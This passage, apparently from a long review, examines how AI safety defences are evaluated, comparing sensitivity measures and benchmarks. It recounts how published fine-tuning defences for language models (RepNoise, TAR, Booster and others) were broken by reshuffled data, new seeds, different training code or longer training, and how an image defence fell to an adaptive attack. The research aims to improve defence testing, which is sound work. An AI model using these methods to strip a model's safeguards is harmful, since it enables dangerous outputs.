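Adkins and colleagues excluded any configuration that diverged (broke down numerically) in more than 10 per cent of runs. For the other configurations, they averaged only the runs that did not diverge. This is reasonable for studying typical performance, but for a defence it would remove some of the most important results, because a developer needs to know if a configuration fails completely one time in ten.

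### Forcing one configuration on every environment

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) focus on the cross-environment score in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*. They first run every configuration a few times in every environment and replace each score with the share of scores in that environment that it beats. They then pick the configuration with the highest average share and run it many more times.

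They applied it to four algorithms in six small environments. The algorithms ranked the same with one shared configuration each as with separate tuning for each environment. But DeepQ, which had looked reliable in every environment when tuned separately, did worse than random behaviour in two of the six under its best shared configuration, because the settings with the highest average score performed poorly in those two.

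Their study also shows that such comparisons need many runs. They simulated 10,000 papers, tuning each of the four algorithms separately for each environment and then ranking them. With three runs per configuration, the ranking was wrong 47 per cent of the time in one environment and 54 per cent in another. With 30 runs, it was still wrong 22 per cent of the time in the first environment.

Noise makes sensitivity look larger than it is. In the earlier example of 36 equally good configurations, chance alone brought the lowest score down from 14 per cent to about 7. Suppose a team repeats those tests on three models. Tuning for each model will seem to cut successful attacks by about seven percentage points. The best shared configuration will seem to cut them by only about four, because averaging over three models cancels some of the noise. The team would measure a sensitivity of about three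 percentage points when the true value is zero.

### Which hyperparameters matter

Low effective dimensionality is most useful to people who know which hyperparameters to tune. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied which ones to tune in algorithms that learn behaviour from recorded data. They trained 162,864 policies (programs that choose actions) with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. For each algorithm and dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between each hyperparameter and the score, and then each hyperparameter's share of the total.

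Most algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters. For one algorithm, VQ-BeT, the top three of twelve accounted for 74.5 per cent of the total, compared with 25 per cent if all twelve had mattered equally. On Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. On tasks with continuous movements, such as controlling a robot arm, the most important hyperparameter often changed from one dataset to the next. For another algorithm, ACT, the learning rate mattered most overall, but on several datasets the number of actions the policy plans at once mattered more.

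Effective dimensionality could mislead here because it counts every hyperparameter that has to change in even one environment. If three models each need a different hyperparameter adjusted, the effective dimensionality can be 3, although a developer with one of those models needs to adjust only one. But the developer doesn't know in advance which hyperparameter that is, so the higher figure may be a fair guide to the work involved.

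Rank correlation detects hyperparameters for which higher values are steadily better or worse. If the best value lies in the middle of the range and both ends are bad, the correlation can be near zero even though the hyperparameter is crucial. Omi and colleagues found the same leading hyperparameters when they repeated the analysis without the runs at the edges of the ranges, but this check would not reveal a hyperparameter of that kind.

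They also tested how far better defaults can replace tuning. They pooled the best 10 per cent of configurations from each dataset and used the median value of each hyperparameter as the new default. On 25 held-out environments, the average score (leaving out the top and bottom quarters) was 0.47 with the software library's defaults, 0.70 with the new ones and 0.93 with full tuning. Poor defaults therefore accounted for half of the apparent need for tuning, much as Probst and colleagues had found for the elastic net.

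### One configuration for nine training tasks

The AlgoPerf benchmark directly tests the claim that one setting works everywhere. Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 13 entries on nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and predicting the properties of molecules. Each entry had to use the same configuration for every task, except for the batch size, and was given a time limit to reach each task's target score. The winner, a version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule, reached six of the nine targets. No entry reached the target for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

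The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. Its configuration phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only between about 8,000 and 113,000, so the average was barely used and the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth. Similarly, if a defence has a configuration that causes no trouble on any model, the defence may do very little at that configuration.

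To study tuning, the researchers ran 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on all nine tasks. They scored each run by dividing the time limit by the time the run took to reach the target, using projected times for some runs that had not reached it. In the table, a configuration fails if its average score is 0.2 or less. The fourth row shows sensitivity without the normalisation, calculated as the third row minus the second.

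| | NAdamW | DiLoCo | Muon | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters (lower/higher count) | 3/7 | 4/5 | 5/9 | 7/7 |
| Best single configuration | 0.989 | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.583 |
| Tuned for each task | 1.509 | 1.279 | 1.973 | 1.403 |
| Difference | 0.520 | 0.493 | 1.046 | 0.820 |
| Share of tuned score retained (%) | 65.5 | 61.4 | 47.0 | 41.5 |
| Configurations that failed (%) | 70 | 1 | 71 | 85 |

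Kasimbeg and colleagues report the share retained. AdEMAMix depends most on tuning by that measure, but Muon does if we use the difference instead. Muon has the largest absolute loss because it is the fastest of the four with tuning, though it is still the second fastest without it. The choice of measure also determines whether NAdamW or DiLoCo depends on tuning least.

Much of the tuning consists of choosing a learning rate, which can need to change with the model even when the data stay the same. Two of the nine tasks train different speech-recognition models on the same recordings, and the learning rates in NAdamW's best 5 per cent of configurations for one model hardly overlapped with those for the other.

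The researchers do not dismiss the count entirely. They point out that an algorithm with more hyperparameters will suffer more when the tuning budget is limited. This is the best argument for still reporting the count, because the number of hyperparameters affects how long it takes to find good configurations, and sensitivity only describes how good those configurations are once they are found.

### How the measures can mislead

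Adkins and colleagues acknowledge that both of their measures depend on the choice of environments, and that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy ones. Defence A, for example, had a sensitivity of 0.3 on two models. If the team adds eight models on which all three values score 0.9, the sensitivity drops to 0.06. If it adds twelve, the effective dimensionality falls from 1 to 0. In both cases, the defence still needs different values on the original two models.

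Normalisation partly counteracts this by stretching small differences in environments where most scores are close together. But it also makes each result depend on the other scores in the comparison. Suppose a defended model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests with tuning and 90 per cent with the shared configuration. If the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the scores are 20 and 95 per cent, the normalised loss is 5/75, or about 0.07. If they are 85 and 95 per cent, the same five-point loss becomes 0.5. Including a few very weak defences would make every other defence look less sensitive, so it's safer to publish the loss in percentage points as well.

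The tested ranges matter just as much. In the AlgoPerf sweep, DiLoCo's learning rates spanned a factor of about three, while NAdamW's spanned a factor of 500, so DiLoCo's failure rate of 1 per cent is weak evidence of robustness. On the leaderboard, DiLoCo came last and reached only two targets. The centre of the range can also favour one method. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with six variants over about 27,000 runs. It drew all the configurations from a region around one tuned for the standard algorithm. It found that a change meant to make the algorithm more robust to its hyperparameters did not do so, but the variants may have done better with configurations from other regions.

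Finally, both measures use averages, and the configuration with the best average may not be the safest. Patterson and colleagues describe a simple balancing task in which one step size gave the highest average reward, another gave the best successful runs and a third gave the fewest complete failures. A team testing a defence could replace the average over models with the score on the model where the defence performs worst.

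### What defence papers report instead

No paper on a safety defence seems to report sensitivity, effective dimensionality or tunability by name. Five searches of preprints found none, although a paper could report an equivalent figure under another name. Other fields have taken up the idea. For example, *PMO-Dock* (2026), a benchmark for programs that design molecules, defines hyperparameter sensitivity as the performance a method loses when it cannot use the best configuration for the task.

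Defence papers usually vary one or two settings and list the scores. *DiffuGuard* (2025), for example, gives attack success rates at several values of two settings for a defence of language models that generate text by diffusion (filling in many masked words at a time). *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) summarises such results as a range and a standard deviation over three learning rates on one set of images. These figures show how much the score varies, but not how much tuning would improve it. As *HyperSHAP* (2025) points out, a default that is already the best configuration has zero tunability, however badly other configurations perform.

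Results from a single case can't establish that a method works without case-by-case tuning. With only one environment, the two terms in the definition of Φ are identical, so sensitivity is zero for every method. *ADE* (2026) has this problem. It describes a way to make a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent, unlearn part of its training. A grid of nine configurations gave stable results in four scenarios, all involving the same simulated hopping robot, and the paper concludes that the method needs no search for each task. The researchers' use of one default on all their tasks is better evidence for that conclusion.

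The closest thing to a measure of tunability in work on defences comes from research on graph neural networks, which classify the points in a network, such as papers linked by citations. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) plots the accuracy and robustness of each defence before and after tuning. Most improved substantially, but GNNGuard hardly improved on its defaults, and another defence improved little on one of the datasets. Designers had mostly tuned these defences for other conditions, so some of the gain probably reflects unsuitable defaults.

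Some teams have already done most of the work needed to calculate sensitivity. Goren and colleagues ran the same 36 configurations of AlignTree on three language models, which is the right design, but they report only an average and a spread for each model. The calculation needs the score of each configuration on each model. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, have far more data. They evaluated 19,208 configurations of adversarial training, covering nine hyperparameters, three image models and two attack strengths, using 50,000 hours of processor time. They found that using different settings for the ordinary and adversarial phases of training could cut the error on attacked images by up to 43 per cent. A method that used the same settings for both phases would have fewer hyperparameters but, in such cases, much worse results.

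Comparisons between defences are less reliable when nobody measures how much each defence depends on tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) examines nine unlearning methods, which aim to remove information from models that handle both images and text. Most benchmarks in this area train every method with the same settings, and the study found that this practice could support two contradictory conclusions about which method is better. Many configurations damaged the knowledge the model should have kept as much as the knowledge it should have lost. The strongest methods did much better after a separate search for each method's settings.

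*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain and colleagues) searched 30 configurations for each of two defences, Booster and a version of TAR. The search used Optuna, a program that can choose each new configuration based on earlier results. This finds a good configuration efficiently, but separate searches on different models will generally try different configurations, so there is no common set from which to pick the best shared one. To calculate sensitivity, a team would have to run the same list on every model, as Kasimbeg and colleagues did with their 100 configurations. It would also need to choose a score. Hossain and colleagues scored each configuration by how harmful the model's answers were after one fixed, weakened attack, which they had tuned on the undefended model. A sensitivity based on such scores would describe how well one configuration holds up across models against that attack, and a different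 attack could favour a different configuration on each model.

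## The case for testing every claim against an attacker who adapts

Security researchers have a more basic objection to sweeps that use one fixed attack. These sweeps test each configuration against that attack only, but a real attacker can study the defence and choose a different attack. An image defence from 2018 shows how much difference this can make.

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) proposed cleaning up an image before a classifier sees it. Their defence replaces a small number of pixels, mostly in the background, with randomly chosen neighbours, and then smooths the image. Classifiers tolerate this kind of random noise, but it can spoil an attacker's calculated changes. The defence has three hyperparameters: the number of pixels replaced, the size of the window from which the replacements come, and a coefficient that controls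 the smoothing. Prakash and colleagues presented this small number as an advantage over defences that retrain the classifier. They searched for good values on 300 images held out from the test. They found that the best values could differ between attacks, but used a single configuration against all of them to demonstrate the defence's robustness.

In their tests, six attacks cut the classifier's accuracy on images it had originally labelled correctly to between 5 and 26 per cent, and the defence raised it to between 80 and 93 per cent. Widening the window from 5 to 100 changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points under any attack, and replacing anywhere from 10 to 1,000 pixels changed it by at most 8 points. Accuracy dropped sharply only at 10,000 pixels, by as much as 25 points. A developer could reasonably have concluded that the defence needed little tuning.

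In the same year, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) reported an attack on the code that Prakash and colleagues had released. The attack reduced accuracy to 0 per cent, even under a stricter limit on changes to the image than the original paper had set. In 97 per cent of cases, it also made the classifier give a label the attackers had chosen. Because the defence uses randomness, Athalye and Carlini counted a success only if the classifier gave that label in nine runs out of ten.

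The two papers assumed different attackers. In the original tests, the attacker could see the classifier's weights but calculated each attack as if the defence did not exist. Athalye and Carlini included the defence in the calculation. Prakash and colleagues had considered it a strength that swapping pixels at random gives an attacker no gradient to follow, but Athalye and Carlini overcame this with an existing method of approximating gradients. They also relied on a well-known attack that the original paper had left out on the grounds that it did not scale well to large images.

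Athalye and Carlini call an attacker who is unaware of the defence "oblivious". Carlini had helped to define this threat model in earlier work, which described it as an extremely weak test that some defences still failed. Athalye and Carlini argue that passing it is of no practical use, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. They attacked only the released implementation, so they did not show that Pixel Deflection fails at every setting. But it did fail at the recommended setting, which the original sweeps did not reveal.

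### Why a flat curve says little about the worst case

In the earlier notation, H(d, a) is the harmfulness score when the defender uses configuration d and the attacker uses configuration a. An ordinary sensitivity study fixes one attack, a₀, and plots H(d, a₀) for several values of d. The worst case for each configuration is

W(d) = maxₐ H(d, a) ≥ H(d, a₀)

The fixed attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. Suppose a fixed attack succeeds 6, 5 and 6 per cent of the time against three configurations, while attacks tuned against each one succeed 8, 90 and 40 per cent of the time. The fixed attack's success rate barely changes across the configurations and is lowest for the second, which an adapting attacker breaks most easily.

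A flat curve is no more reassuring when the attack is strong. If an attack succeeds every time against every configuration, tuning gains nothing, so hyperparameter sensitivity and effective dimensionality are both zero. These measures are therefore useful only for a defence that already works.

### RepNoise and the order of the data

An attacker who can fine-tune a language model has many more choices than one who alters pixels. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, describe RepNoise, a defence for models whose weights an attacker has obtained. Its loss has three parts:

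loss = ordinary-answer loss + noise weight × noise loss − ascent weight × harmful-answer loss

The noise loss falls as the model's activations on harmful texts come to resemble random noise. Subtracting the harmful-answer loss makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. Together, the two terms are meant to remove the information an attacker would need to make the model harmful again.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned defended and undefended versions of Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful questions and answers, using three learning rates and either 1,000 or 10,000 examples. A classifier scored the models' answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). After these attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the defended one between 0.08 and 0.13.

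Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the test with the same released model, code, data and hyperparameters, but shuffled the fine-tuning examples, which the original code had presented in the same order every time. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models scored almost the same as the undefended model did after the same attack.

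The original scores were not wrong. They lay within the range of the five runs, and Qi and colleagues reproduced them when they turned shuffling off. But they described one ordering of the data, and an attacker is free to try several orderings and keep the most harmful model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

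1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 0.2 probability of success, an attacker has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 89 per cent chance in ten. An average would hide a single high score, since four runs that score 0.1 and one that scores 0.7 have a mean of only 0.22.

Qi and colleagues also replaced the original training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and publishes training tools. The attack became more consistent, and the defended model proved as vulnerable as the undefended one. The two programs differed slightly in which parts of each text counted towards the loss, so it is hard to say exactly what caused the change. Few researchers would think to list the attacker's training program as a hyperparameter, but here it affected whether the defence appeared to work.

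### What the RepNoise paper disclosed

Rosati and colleagues had already reported that RepNoise was fragile. They say in their limitations section that it is sensitive to hyperparameters and fails against attacks with higher learning rates and more data. In an appendix, they call the method "very sensitive" and show what happens when the defender changes one thing about how the defence is trained. All the scores below come from the same fixed attack, the strongest in the main results.

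| Change to the defender's configuration | Harmfulness after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| Double the learning rate | 0.74 |
| Train for two epochs instead of one | 0.78 |
| Multiply the noise weight by ten | 0.38 |
| Divide the noise weight by ten | 0.75 |
| Use random seed 7 instead of 42 | 0.75 |
| Use random seed 17 instead of 42 | 0.77 |
| No defence at all | 0.73 |

Six of these changes badly weaken the defence, and five of them leave the model about as harmful as one with no defence. Rosati and colleagues found the working configuration with a grid search over five ascent weights, six noise weights, seven learning rates and three training lengths. A full grid of those values has 630 configurations. For the other models they tested, they ran new searches and chose a learning rate 50 times higher.

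The seeds in this table appear to be those used to train the defence, since the original attack code had no randomness. A defender can train with several seeds and release the most resistant model, but Qi and colleagues varied the attacker's seeds, which the defender cannot control.

Rosati and colleagues write that they chose seed 42 at random and did not optimise it. But it was their standard seed, so they probably used it when searching for the other settings, and the configuration they found may suit that seed best. They left averages over seeds out of the main paper because of the sensitivity. For seed 17, the appendix's text describes a model that withstood an even longer attack, but its table shows one that failed.

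This is a more candid account than most defence papers give, and a careful reader could have learned from it that RepNoise needs extensive tuning. But it took reruns of the attack to show that the recommended configuration could fail against the same attacks used in the main results table.

### TAR and the average over 28 attacks

Qi and colleagues found the same problem in TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), which is meant to stop attackers from restoring hazardous knowledge. TAR first unlearns the knowledge by pushing the model's activations on hazardous texts towards random vectors. It then simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights to keep the knowledge hard to recover. Its designers tested it against what they called 28 adversaries and claimed it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

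Qi and colleagues reran three of these attacks five times each on the released model, using the original code. Before the attacks, the model answered about 25 per cent of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly, no better than guessing. TAR's designers had reported that two of the attacks did not raise accuracy and that the third raised it to about 45 per cent. In the reruns, each attack's best result was above 60 per cent, close to the original model's score before unlearning. As with RepNoise, the published figures fell within the range of the rerun results.

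TAR's designers also made the defence look stronger by averaging their results across the 28 adversaries. Most of these adversaries used fine-tuning with different hyperparameters, and 20 of them used the same dataset. TAR's designers had found that one kind of fine-tuning largely broke the defence, but only two of the 28 adversaries used it. Suppose that those two attacks restored accuracy to 60 per cent and the other 26 left it at 25 per cent. The average would be only 27.5 per cent, even though an attacker could reach 60 per cent by choosing either of the two attacks that work.

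None of these reruns was an adaptive attack, since Qi and colleagues only repeated existing tests. They then examined how TAR changes the course of fine-tuning, and they suspect that its protection relies on training becoming unstable in the first few steps. An attack they designed with this in mind recovered the knowledge far more consistently than the original attacks. The original sweep was wide but had not covered that configuration.

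The test format also mattered. Qi and colleagues asked the first released version of TAR the same biosecurity questions in the model's usual chat format, and took its answers from the full text of its replies. Its accuracy rose from about 25 per cent to more than 45 per cent without any fine-tuning. TAR's designers independently released a second version after removing biology texts that had contaminated the data for preserving ordinary knowledge. The new version no longer had this weakness, but it often replied with nonsense to harmless questions such as what microbiology is.

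Both versions had lost much of their usefulness, as the scores below show. All are percentages.

| Test | No defence | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

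A paper that measured utility with MMLU alone would report a loss of about ten points, which some developers might accept. But the mathematics score shows that the model can barely do some ordinary tasks. The last row suggests that the defence, which targets hazardous knowledge, also weakened the model's earlier training to refuse harmful requests in general.

These losses also make the unlearning score harder to interpret. A model can do badly on questions about hazardous biology because it has lost the knowledge or because the defence has damaged its ability to answer. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning TAR on texts chosen to preserve ordinary knowledge largely restored its accuracy on the biosecurity questions, which suggests that the model still had much of the knowledge.

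### Sweeps over the settings of later fine-tuning

Some researchers have responded by testing their defences over a range of settings for the later fine-tuning. In *Antidote*, Huang and colleagues compared six methods while varying the learning rate ten-thousandfold and the training length from 1 to 40 epochs. They used Llama 2 7B, and the customer's data was a mix of school mathematics problems and harmful examples. The table gives their results for training length. Lisa and LDIFS are defences that keep the model from drifting too far during fine-tuning.

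| Harmful answers (%) | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 40 epochs | Average accuracy in mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.5 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 24.0 |
| RepNoise | 76.3 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 23.6 |
| Lisa | 55.4 | 54.8 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 15.4 |
| LDIFS | 56.7 | 61.5 | 64.9 | 68.5 | 72.4 | 5.6 |
| Antidote | 61.5 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 16.2 |

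Antidote does hold steady while Lisa and LDIFS get worse, as Huang and colleagues set out to show. But steadiness is useful only when the rate of harmful answers is also low, and roughly two in three of Antidote's answers are harmful. Its accuracy on the customer's task is also about a third lower than without a defence. The undefended model's curve is even flatter, with a range of 3.4 points against Antidote's 5.3.

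The results for the learning rate are similar. Between the lowest and highest rates, the share of harmful answers rose from 53 to 80 per cent without a defence, from 53 to 79 with LDIFS and from 54 to 69 with Antidote. At the lowest rate, the models learned almost nothing from the customer's data, so the lower share of harmful answers there matters little in practice. The paper's text gives Antidote's average loss of accuracy across these rates as 0.38 percentage points, but the figures in its table give 3.5.

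RepNoise gave almost no protection in this comparison. Huang and colleagues trained their own version, under conditions quite different from those in the original paper. RepNoise works with so few hyperparameter settings that their version may have been poorly tuned. A developer could not tell from the table whether the defence itself was weak or had been badly configured.

Antidote's own setting, the mask ratio, trades accuracy for fewer harmful answers. In a test on classifying film reviews, raising the ratio from 0.01 to 0.25 cut harmful answers from 74 to 57 per cent, but accuracy fell from 95 to 80 per cent. The paper gives 0.2 as the default, but its main result for that task is identical to this sweep's result at 0.1, so it is unclear which value Huang and colleagues used.

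In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) claim protection over a wider range of fine-tuning settings than Booster offers. Before fine-tuning, Antibody trains the model so that small changes to the weights do little to improve its predictions of harmful answers. During fine-tuning, it gives less weight to examples for which the model is more likely to refuse than to give the answer in the data. As the number of epochs rose from 10 to 100, harmful answers increased significantly with Booster but stayed below 10 per cent with Antibody. Harmful answers began to rise significantly with Antibody only when the learning rate reached 0.0001, ten times the default.

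That is a real improvement over Booster, but the default learning rate in the Antidote experiments is at the edge of Antibody's range. The result also depends on the customer's data. With Antibody, the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 1.5 per cent of prompts after fine-tuning on three of the four datasets, but to 24 per cent after fine-tuning on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. With Lisa, the AlpacaEval figure was 11 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues trained on AlpacaEval for 100 epochs and ran only one seed.

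Both papers assume fine-tuning as a service, where the company controls the training settings, so these sweeps mainly show how far it can vary those settings to suit honest customers. A customer who knew about Antidote or Antibody would adapt by writing different harmful examples, and varying the learning rate does not test for that. Once the weights are public, the attacker can also skip the second stage of Antibody, which cut harmful answers from 13.0 to 4.4 per cent in the paper's ablation.

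### Training for longer

An attacker with the weights can also keep training the model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this alone in *A Few Steps Further*. They applied six defences, including Booster, to four language models and fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples at three learning rates, giving 72 runs. They saved the model at 21 points in each run and measured the harmfulness of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy on general multiple-choice questions.

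All 72 models were more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as without a defence, so in many cases the defences did not delay the attack much either.

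Zloczower and colleagues connect this to how the defences work. Each protects the model against a limited version of the attacker, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack, and nothing enforces the protection once training moves the model beyond that limit. Zloczower and colleagues also point to an established check for image defences, which is to double the number of attack steps and confirm that the attack does no better.

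The count of 72 out of 72 overstates the problem, because an increase of 0.022 counts as much as one of 0.520. The clearest exception is VAA, a defence that trains the model to stay safe when its weights change, with most emphasis on the examples the model currently handles worst. On Zephyr 7B, VAA kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the defended model scored only 0.425 on the general questions before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and it fell to 0.378 after the attack with the highest learning rate. Guessing would score roughly 0.25 on most of these questions. VAA prevented the attack, but in that configuration it also made the model much less useful.

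Other runs show why researchers need to track both harmfulness and general accuracy. With VAA on Qwen3 8B at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general accuracy dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. The attacker ended up with a model that was somewhat harmful and nearly useless, which is arguably a success for the defence. With Vaccine on Llama 2 7B, by contrast, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and general accuracy improved.

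Zloczower and colleagues used only one seed per run and one set of harmful examples, and they did not test RepNoise or TAR. They deliberately adapted only the attack's length, so their results probably understate what a skilled attacker could do. They also cannot say whether VAA would withstand even longer training on Zephyr.

### The defenders' reply

Designers of defences can answer that no protection works against every attacker, and that people find limited protection useful in other fields. Qi and colleagues give the example of a safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that it can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Nobody considers the rating dishonest just because a burglar with more time could get in.

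A limited threat model can also be realistic. A company that does its own fine-tuning controls the learning rate. Some users remove a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it on harmless data, and they will not keep rerunning the process until it produces a dangerous model. Qi and colleagues agree that protecting against such cases would be progress, provided that researchers specify which cases they mean.

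Rosati and colleagues consider a defence viable if an attack would need more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. On this view, an attack that eventually works does not refute the defence unless it stays within that budget. One run of their larger attack took 26 minutes on average, so if one run in five succeeds against RepNoise, an attacker would need roughly two hours and ten minutes on average. That might discourage someone who was only curious, but hardly anyone with a serious purpose. The same fivefold increase could matter more for a much larger model, although one successful attacker can share the result, and then nobody else has to run the attack.

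The reply is valid, but it does not justify the original claims for RepNoise and TAR. Qi and colleagues mostly used attacks that each paper said its defence could withstand, and the defences still failed. A safe designer who claimed the 15-minute rating would have to show that the safe lasts 15 minutes on every attempt, including the fifth. The equivalent claim for a fine-tuning defence would cover the most harmful result from a stated number of runs, within stated limits on data, training time and method.

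Adaptive testing has weaknesses too. If an attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attacker may have been unimaginative, and there is no general way to tell which. Tests designed around different defences are also hard to compare. And combining adaptive testing with a sweep of the defender's settings takes a lot of computation. Testing 36 configurations of a defence with 40 tries at each attack, the number Hossain and colleagues allow, would require 1,440 fine-tuning runs for one model and one kind of attack. At 26 minutes each, the runs would take 26 days.

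By the inequality above, a fixed attack gives a lower bound on the worst case, so a configuration that fails against it will also fail against an attacker who adapts. A team can therefore save work by using a fixed attack to reject bad configurations, then searching for stronger attacks only for the few that survive. But results from the fixed attack alone aren't enough to approve a configuration or to call a defence insensitive to its settings.

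## The case for tuning defences fully and disclosing the cost

A defence can fail a test because it is weak or because the people running the test chose poor settings for it. For example, when Huang and colleagues found that RepNoise gave almost no protection, they were using their own version of a method that works in very few configurations. Some researchers therefore want evaluators to tune every defence for each model and attack they test it on, and to report how much tuning they did.

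The main reason to tune defences fully is that designers choose default settings for their own experiments, which usually differ from other people's. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) compared the tests behind 24 recent defences against harmful fine-tuning, and found that more than 60 per cent used a combination of datasets that no other defence's tests used. An evaluator who puts several defences through one common test will therefore run most of them in conditions their default settings weren't chosen for.

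### Seven defences at their default settings

For the TAMPERBENCH benchmark, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. All seven change the model before an attacker gets it. Two are Booster and TAR. Of the other five, CTRL rewrites the training texts in a more predictable form, T-Vaccine disturbs the activations of selected layers during safety training, and SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. CRL groups the activations on harmful prompts close together, and RSN-Tune retrains only the neurons that respond to harmful requests.

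The researchers mostly used the settings that the original papers gave for models of this size. They then searched for the best configuration of each attack on each of the 21 defended models. They assumed an attacker wants a model that is capable as well as harmful, so they discarded any attack that reduced the model's score by more than a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They reported the highest harmfulness score among the remaining attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

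Most of the defences had little effect on harmfulness. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left it within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to less than 0.1, which is worse than guessing. The attacks still raised those models' harmfulness to 0.70 or more.

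Some of these results may be due to the settings. Hossain and colleagues had already changed two defaults that worked badly. They trained CTRL for 5 epochs instead of 50, and they raised SDD's learning rate fortyfold because the original rate had little defensive effect. Even at 5 epochs, CTRL ruined the Llama models, but so did ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts without CTRL's rewriting. The researchers suggest that the training settings or the texts may need adjusting, so this test is weak evidence about CTRL's central idea. They also checked their version of Booster on an older model, Llama 2 7B, where it cut harmfulness after an attack from 0.18 to 0.03, so the code evidently could work, at least in that setting.

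But poor tuning by the evaluators can't explain every failure. Hossain and colleagues also attacked five defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that the defences' designers had trained and released. In each case, at least one attack pushed harmfulness above 0.74. The TAR model held up best. Its highest harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro score was only 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that gap arose because the TAR model often didn't answer with a letter, and its score rose to 0.24 when another language model graded the answers.

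### Thirty configurations of Booster and TAR

Hossain and colleagues then tuned two of the defences, Booster and TAR-V, the version of TAR that simulates a single attack step. Because designers had built several of the defences to withstand weaker attackers, they also created a weakened attack, which lasts at most 64 steps and uses data that is only 2 per cent harmful. If it processes 16 examples per step, as the full-strength attacks do, the model sees only about 20 harmful examples. The tuning had three steps for each model:

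1. Try 40 configurations of the weakened attack on the undefended model and keep the most damaging one.
2. Try 30 configurations of the defence, run that one attack on each, and keep the configuration with the lowest harmfulness score.
3. Search again for the best weakened attack and the best full-strength attack on the defended model.

Tuning helped against the weakened attack, though by very different amounts. Tuning Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. Tuning TAR-V cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version, tuned or not.

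The tuned defences also did less damage to the models' general ability in five of the six combinations of defence and model. With tuning, Booster lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 points instead of 14, and TAR-V lowered Llama 3 8B's by 7 instead of 13. This is surprising, because the search in step 2 didn't measure general ability. It could have selected a configuration that made the model produce nonsense, since nonsense is scored as harmless. The default settings were apparently worse for both safety and utility, so these developers would not have had to give up one for the other. The researchers used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so a score near 0.4 has a standard error of about two points. Differences of six points are therefore probably real, but differences of one or two points might not be.

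The Booster result on Qwen3 8B is good evidence that a default setting can make a defence look weaker than it is. Step 3 makes this evidence more convincing than a sweep that tests only one fixed attack, because the score of 0.07 comes from a new search for attacks and not just from the attack used for tuning.

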